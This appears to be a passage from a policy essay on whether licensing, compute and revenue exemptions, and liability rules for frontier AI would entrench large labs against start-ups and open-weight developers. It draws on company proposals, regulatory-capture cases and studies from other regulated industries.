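Incumbents can also spread some of the cost across several models. If half of the $20 million paid for security and staff that a developer needed regardless of how many models it released, a company releasing five models a year would pay $12 million per model, while a newcomer releasing one would pay the full $20 million. Delay could cost the newcomer even more. If it spends $15 million a month on salaries and computing, a two-month review costs it $30 million, while an incumbent can keep selling its older models.

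The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill includes support for small businesses and waives application fees for some applicants. Waiving the fee would help little, because it is likely to be a small part of the total cost of getting a license. Exempting small companies would help more. Anthropic (2026) proposes rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

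An exemption for smaller companies delays the cost of compliance until a company outgrows the exemption. If it ended at $500 million in revenue, a developer with $495 million that signed a $10 million customer would have to spend $20 million on compliance. OpenAI says in its blueprint for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), that the rules should not lock "today's industry structure into law". Khan (2026) replies in a commentary of the same title that audits and evaluations would still act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up reaching the frontier. The blueprint doesn't say where the threshold is or who pays.

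### Records and reputations

The scoring system in the Center for AI Policy's bill could favor incumbents because it gives credit for resources, reputation and a record of forecasting. Suppose officials award up to ten points for each of five items and require 35 to pass. An incumbent and a start-up submit identical plans for containing the model, preventing theft and reporting incidents, and each gets 24 points for them. The incumbent gets another 17 for its forecasting record and resources, for a total of 41. The start-up gets 7 for those two items and fails with 31.

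The start-up could improve its forecasting record only by training models and predicting what they will do, but it needs a permit to train the large ones. Forecasting skill is relevant to safety, so officials have a good reason to ask about it. They could reduce the start-up's disadvantage by accepting forecasts about smaller models, or by letting it train in stages and checking its predictions at each stage.

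Mowshowitz worries that officials could use these factors to lock out newcomers, or even Elon Musk. He doesn't think removing the officials' discretion would fully solve this, because rules that companies couldn't game would have to be stricter for everybody.

Castro, of the Center for Data Innovation think tank, thinks AI labs would start to compete on "regulatory positioning" rather than technical merit. A lab might hire former officials instead of engineers. Investors might also avoid a company whose next product depended on a political judgment. Both effects would favor companies with money and contacts in Washington.

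Licensing can protect the largest companies even when officials are neither corrupt nor biased. Daniel Carpenter, a co-author of *An FDA for AI?*, argued in *Protection without Capture* (2004) that a drug regulator can end up favoring established companies because it is more familiar with them. An AI office that had reviewed nine models from Google would know how Google runs its tests, but it would have to learn this about a new applicant and might reasonably take longer.

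### Influence over the rules

Regulatory capture occurs when companies gain so much influence over their regulator that it serves them instead of the public. In *Licensing AI is not the answer* (Brookings, 2024), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission, describes seeing something like it from the inside. The commission manages more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. Broadcasters originally got theirs on the understanding that they would provide fairness and a diversity of voices. According to Wheeler, the industry then persuaded the government to weaken or drop these conditions. The licenses made broadcasters rich, and they used the resulting political power to protect their position.

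Part of Wheeler's experience doesn't apply to AI. Two radio stations can't use the same frequency in the same town, so licensing one excludes the other. Nothing similar limits how many companies can train a safe model, so an AI law could license every applicant that qualifies. But once licensed, AI companies could still press for weaker conditions, as the broadcasters did.

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) see AI companies' lobbying for licenses as regulatory capture already under way. If the lobbying succeeded, they argue, the companies could dismiss critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that a board deciding who may build the most powerful technology could become the most powerful group in the world, and that ambitious people would then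 try to join the board or the companies it approved.

The risk is greater when officials depend on companies for their knowledge. OpenAI's blueprint would have a federal center work with developers, academics and others on ways to measure how far AI is improving itself. Khan points out that the center would develop these methods with the firms it measures, and that a body free to revise its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party. Because there are only about five frontier labs, she thinks the government could assess them itself, perhaps faster and more independently than private assessors. She also wants public consultation and stated reasons for each change to binding rules, which would give smaller companies a chance to object.

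*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, and that critics fear it will leave out smaller companies and open-source developers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, says a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" shouldn't be in charge of AI safety (*Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, The Canadian Press, 2026). Cohere competes with these companies, so Gomez has an interest in the matter too.

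The same companies have discussed slowing down together. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace and asked for a waiver from antitrust law, which bans agreements that restrict competition. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the waiver request a ruse. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the four consumers suing over an alleged slowdown agreement rely on the companies' public statements.

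Licensing has an advantage over such agreements. If two rivals agree to postpone their next models by six months, each can keep charging for its old one without worrying that the other will release something better. A judge would struggle to tell whether they did it for safety or for money. If the government sets the pace of releases, the companies don't need to negotiate with one another, and smaller rivals can read the rules and challenge them.

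### Shutting out open-weight models

Open-weight models are the largest companies' cheapest competition, and they would fail many of the conditions in the Center for AI Policy's bill. Licensing could therefore remove that competition even if compliance cost nothing and officials were perfectly fair.

Howard argues that licensing could concentrate power so extremely that it destroys society. A general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can always be misused, so in his view the only way to prevent misuse is to deny people direct access to it. The public would get a restricted service, while employees of a few companies could use the whole model, study and modify its weights, and build the next model faster than outsiders can. As their lead grew, other companies and governments would become desperate to catch up, by theft if necessary. Howard would rather give everyone access, because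 he expects most people to use it to create and protect.

Howard's argument applies particularly well to a deployment license that doesn't cover in-house use, because a company's staff could use each model during the review while customers waited. A training license would not widen this gap in access. Howard also claims that developing a model can't be harmful, since a model does nothing until someone uses it, but the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test, is a counterexample.

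Narayanan and Kapoor worry about dependence on a few models even if nobody abuses their power. If thousands of apps use the same model, one security flaw affects them all. If ten employers use the same model to screen job applicants, an applicant it wrongly rejects loses all ten chances instead of one. Open models give companies and researchers alternatives and let outsiders look for faults.

Open-weight models are strong competitors in 2026. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best of them, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on general benchmarks. Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. An incumbent therefore has a few months to charge a high price for a new ability before customers can get a similar one from a model they can run themselves.

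American licensing wouldn't remove Kimi from the internet, and it might even help Kimi's developer. A two-month review of every closed American model would shrink the three-month gap to one month, and a four-month review would put the Chinese model ahead. The effect would be smaller if the Chinese developer trains partly on the answers of released American models, a practice called distillation, because it would have to wait for those models too.

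A license would do more harm to American companies that publish weights, because they would have to obey it. The government would have to restrict Americans' use of foreign open models to protect incumbents from those too. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the Trump administration considered such limits in July. Nvidia organized an open letter against them. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late, and Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign. Anthropic said it opposed a ban, but Masnick argues that its preferred rules would prohibit everything that makes open-weight models good.

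### Whether exemptions and high computing costs answer the critics

Supporters of licensing reply that compute thresholds exempt small firms. In their 2023 article, Narayanan and Kapoor gave the example of Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, whose developer trained it on 384 chips in 60 days. At the lowest rental price they quote, that cost about $800,000. Falcon had 40 billion parameters and trained on about a trillion tokens:

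6 × (40 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 2.4 × 10^23 operations

That is about a fortieth of 10^25, so a license starting there would not have affected Falcon.

But Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous abilities to become cheap. They note that the cost of training an image-recognition model to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. If the cost of matching Grok 4 fell as quickly, it would drop from $490 million to about $11 million in seven years. Officials would then have to choose between keeping the threshold high, which would protect competition but let small companies train such models without a license, and lowering it to cover those companies.

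Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that licensing would gain a few years at most, and that enforcing it for longer would take extraordinary government powers. A pause campaigner might accept that and still want those years for safety work.

Exemptions based on revenue create a similar conflict. Under Anthropic's proposal, a new company could spend $900 million a year on research, train a model as strong as Grok 4 and remain exempt until its AI revenue passed $500 million. The exemption would help competition, but the model would be just as dangerous as if a large company had built it.

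Broad rules can also reach many companies besides the frontier labs. By September 1, 2026, the European Commission had sent questions about safety, security, copyright and transparency to more than 30 AI companies, according to Mills. American legislators seem aware of the problem. In a document about the draft Great American AI Act, the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) criticized a California law on training data because it applies to developers of every size.

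Supporters also say that the cost of computing keeps small companies away from the frontier with or without a license. This is a good answer to the complaint about compliance costs, since $20 million is little compared with the $490 million needed to match Grok 4. It doesn't answer the complaint about discretion, because an official can still refuse a permit to a company that has raised the full amount. Excluding a possible sixth competitor also matters more when there are only about five than it would in an industry of fifty.

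*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) argues the opposite. It blames the concentration of the technology industry on a lack of regulation and calls on Congress to create an expert agency. AI companies depend on data, cloud computing and app stores that a few large firms control, so competition would not necessarily be open without a licensing office. An agency that could make cloud companies serve all AI developers on equal terms might help start-ups more than a licensing exemption would. Wheeler also wants a new agency, but with standards for all AI providers, which would impose some costs on small companies that would be exempt if only the largest models needed a license.

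Campaigners' third reply is that they want the incumbents themselves stopped. This is a fair defense of their motives, but companies can benefit from rules that other people support for better reasons. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this with laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained because their legal competitors had to close that day.

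A halt could preserve the incumbents' positions if it applied only to new models. Suppose company A has the best model when training stops and company B is six months behind. A can go on selling its model, while B can't train a better one. A law could avoid this by letting B train up to A's level, or by taking A's model off the market, as Stop AI would. A might still lose heavily under a halt, because its investors are paying for growth. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors AI could become a $30 trillion market. Anthropic would have little hope of earning that with its 2026 models.

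### Evidence from other regulated industries

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside companies that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and analytics. A week after the law took effect, the sites were using 15% fewer of these companies for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration rose by 17%, roughly the change from seven equal companies to six. Google and Facebook gained. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

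Small app developers fared worse. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) and found that GDPR led about a third of apps to leave the store and that launches of new apps fell by half.

The app study is a good warning about rules that apply to everyone, but it is much less relevant to a license for models that cost $100 million to train, because the GDPR covered hobbyists as well as Google. The website study is more relevant, since it shows nervous customers moving to well-known suppliers. A hospital might likewise avoid an unfamiliar AI company if it feared that the company would lose its license. OpenAI's blueprint would bar federal agencies from using unevaluated frontier systems, so a start-up could not sell to them while it waited for its evaluation.

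Licenses for workers also reduce entry. Blair and Chung (2019), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, compared counties on either side of state borders where only one state required a license for a given job. Licensing reduced the number of people doing the job by 17% to 27%. The size of this effect is a poor guide to the effect of licensing AI developers, because few companies could afford to train a frontier model even without a license requirement, whereas many people could become hairdressers.

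Occupational licensing better illustrates the danger of letting members of an industry run its licensing board. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a state board made up mostly of practicing dentists had told cheaper, non-dentist providers to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court held that the board wasn't automatically exempt from antitrust law. The standards body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning would have a similar conflict of interest if the government required its approval for a license.

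Drug and device regulation is a closer comparison because officials approve products. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) found that the FDA's rules greatly reduced smaller drug companies' ability to develop new medicines. The largest companies suffered much less and gained sales as competition fell. This strongly supports the critics, though it comes from an industry where each new product needs years of trials on patients.

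In medical devices, by contrast, Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk device waited about seven months, or 34%, longer than those that followed. Small companies were less likely to go first. Approval became faster once the FDA published clear guidelines. In AI, the incumbents usually go first, so they might have to teach officials how to judge a new ability, and smaller companies could then apply under the resulting rules. This would help the smaller companies only if the rules were public, unlike those of the 2026 framework.

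Critics of licensing cite the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years, according to *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News. But the Board considered whether the public needed another airline as well as whether it would be safe, and existing airlines could argue that there was no need. Congress began to remove the test of need in 1978 but kept the separate safety certificates, and many new airlines then started flying.

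An AI law could bring back the Board's question by accident. Under a test that weighs a model's benefits against its risks, like the one for auditors in Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, the first model to help design new medicines might pass easily. An official could then decide that a rival's equally risky model added few benefits, because doctors already had the first one. A fixed limit on risk would treat both models the same way.

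### What companies have asked for since 2023

In May 2023, Sam Altman asked Congress for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take a license away. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon made a similar proposal. Two years later, Altman told another Senate hearing that requiring government approval for releases would be "disastrous". OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint still proposes a federal body but would give it no power to approve or block a model.

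| | Altman, 2023 | OpenAI, June 2026 | Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers or models covered | Those above a certain scale of capabilities | The most capable models | Developers above 10^25 operations that also have high revenue or research spending |
| Power to stop a release | Refusing or revoking a license | None | Several options, including court orders |
| If officials miss the deadline | Not specified | The developer may release the model | Not specified |
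| Protection from lawsuits for complying | Not specified | No blanket protection | None |
| State laws on the same risks | Not specified | Federal law replaces them | They stay unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as Anthropic's strictest proposals |

Anthropic's framework doesn't require a license, so a developer could release a model without prior approval. If an independent evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, for example, officials could then ban the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the problem. The framework says officials should hold equally capable models to the same standards, and suggests assigning some evaluators at random so that companies can't choose lenient ones.

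The company's position is stricter in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), which calls for laws that include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. But Amodei considers stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

OpenAI's change of mind about licensing suggests that it came to see a license as a threat to its own releases. If companies wanted licensing only as a barrier to competition, OpenAI would have had reason to keep asking for it. But Altman may also have been adjusting to his audience, since the administration that took office in 2025 was hostile to AI regulation.

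The timing also offers some support for the capture theory, since the leading company has the most to gain if everyone slows down. OpenAI was ahead when it asked for licenses in 2023, and Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei called for a slower pace. But these are only two cases, and Anthropic supported California's SB 53 in 2025, before it overtook OpenAI.

The details of the proposals are better evidence of the companies' motives than the timing. A company trying to protect itself would want immunity from lawsuits, one weak federal law in place of stricter state ones, and a say in how officials measure its models. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for federal preemption and a joint effort on measurement. It rejects blanket immunity, though it had backed the Illinois liability shield two months earlier. Anthropic's framework leaves out most of these advantages and exempts small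 companies. However, it would let officials order a developer to restrict a model already in use, which is impossible once the weights have been downloaded. That rule could seriously hurt a company like Meta without hurting Anthropic.

### Whether liability favors large or small companies

Strict liability can give small companies an advantage, because they have less to lose. Suppose an incumbent has $500 billion in assets and a start-up has $1 billion. Both are considering building a model that would earn $1.5 billion but has a 2% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The incumbent expects to pay $2 billion in damages, so it doesn't build the model. The start-up can lose only its $1 billion, so it expects to pay $20 million and builds the model. If the harm occurred, victims would collect at most 1% of their losses.

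There is some evidence that companies use small firms to avoid liability. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, studied industries whose products or working conditions could cause diseases such as cancer many years later. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. An AI company could do something similar by paying a small, separate firm to carry out its riskiest work. A frontier training run would be harder to hide this way than a chemical process, because the small firm would need hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing.

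Compulsory insurance would reverse the start-up's advantage. If both companies had to buy $10 billion of cover, a fair premium would be $200 million for each, which is a fifth of the start-up's assets and a tiny fraction of the incumbent's. An insurer might also charge the start-up more because it had no safety record, or refuse to cover it. The start-up would have good reason to complain about a refusal, but less reason to complain about a fair premium, because its earlier advantage came from leaving victims unpaid.

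The ARCH Act spares most small companies through its compute threshold and its ban on contracts that would pass a developer's losses to them. The AI LEAD Act has no such threshold, so a start-up with $8 million in the bank could face a lawsuit that cost $5 million to defend, and go out of business even if it won.

Howard would make the people who misuse a model liable instead of the company that made it, as the law usually does with general-purpose tools. This would spare both large and small developers. It would also leave a hospital with a claim against a criminal who probably couldn't pay, which is the problem that strict liability for developers is supposed to solve.

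Strict liability could affect even the small companies it exempts. After a judgment like the one in the warehouse case, a frontier developer might stop publishing weights and sell access only to large customers with their own safety teams. Start-ups might then have no strong American model to build on.
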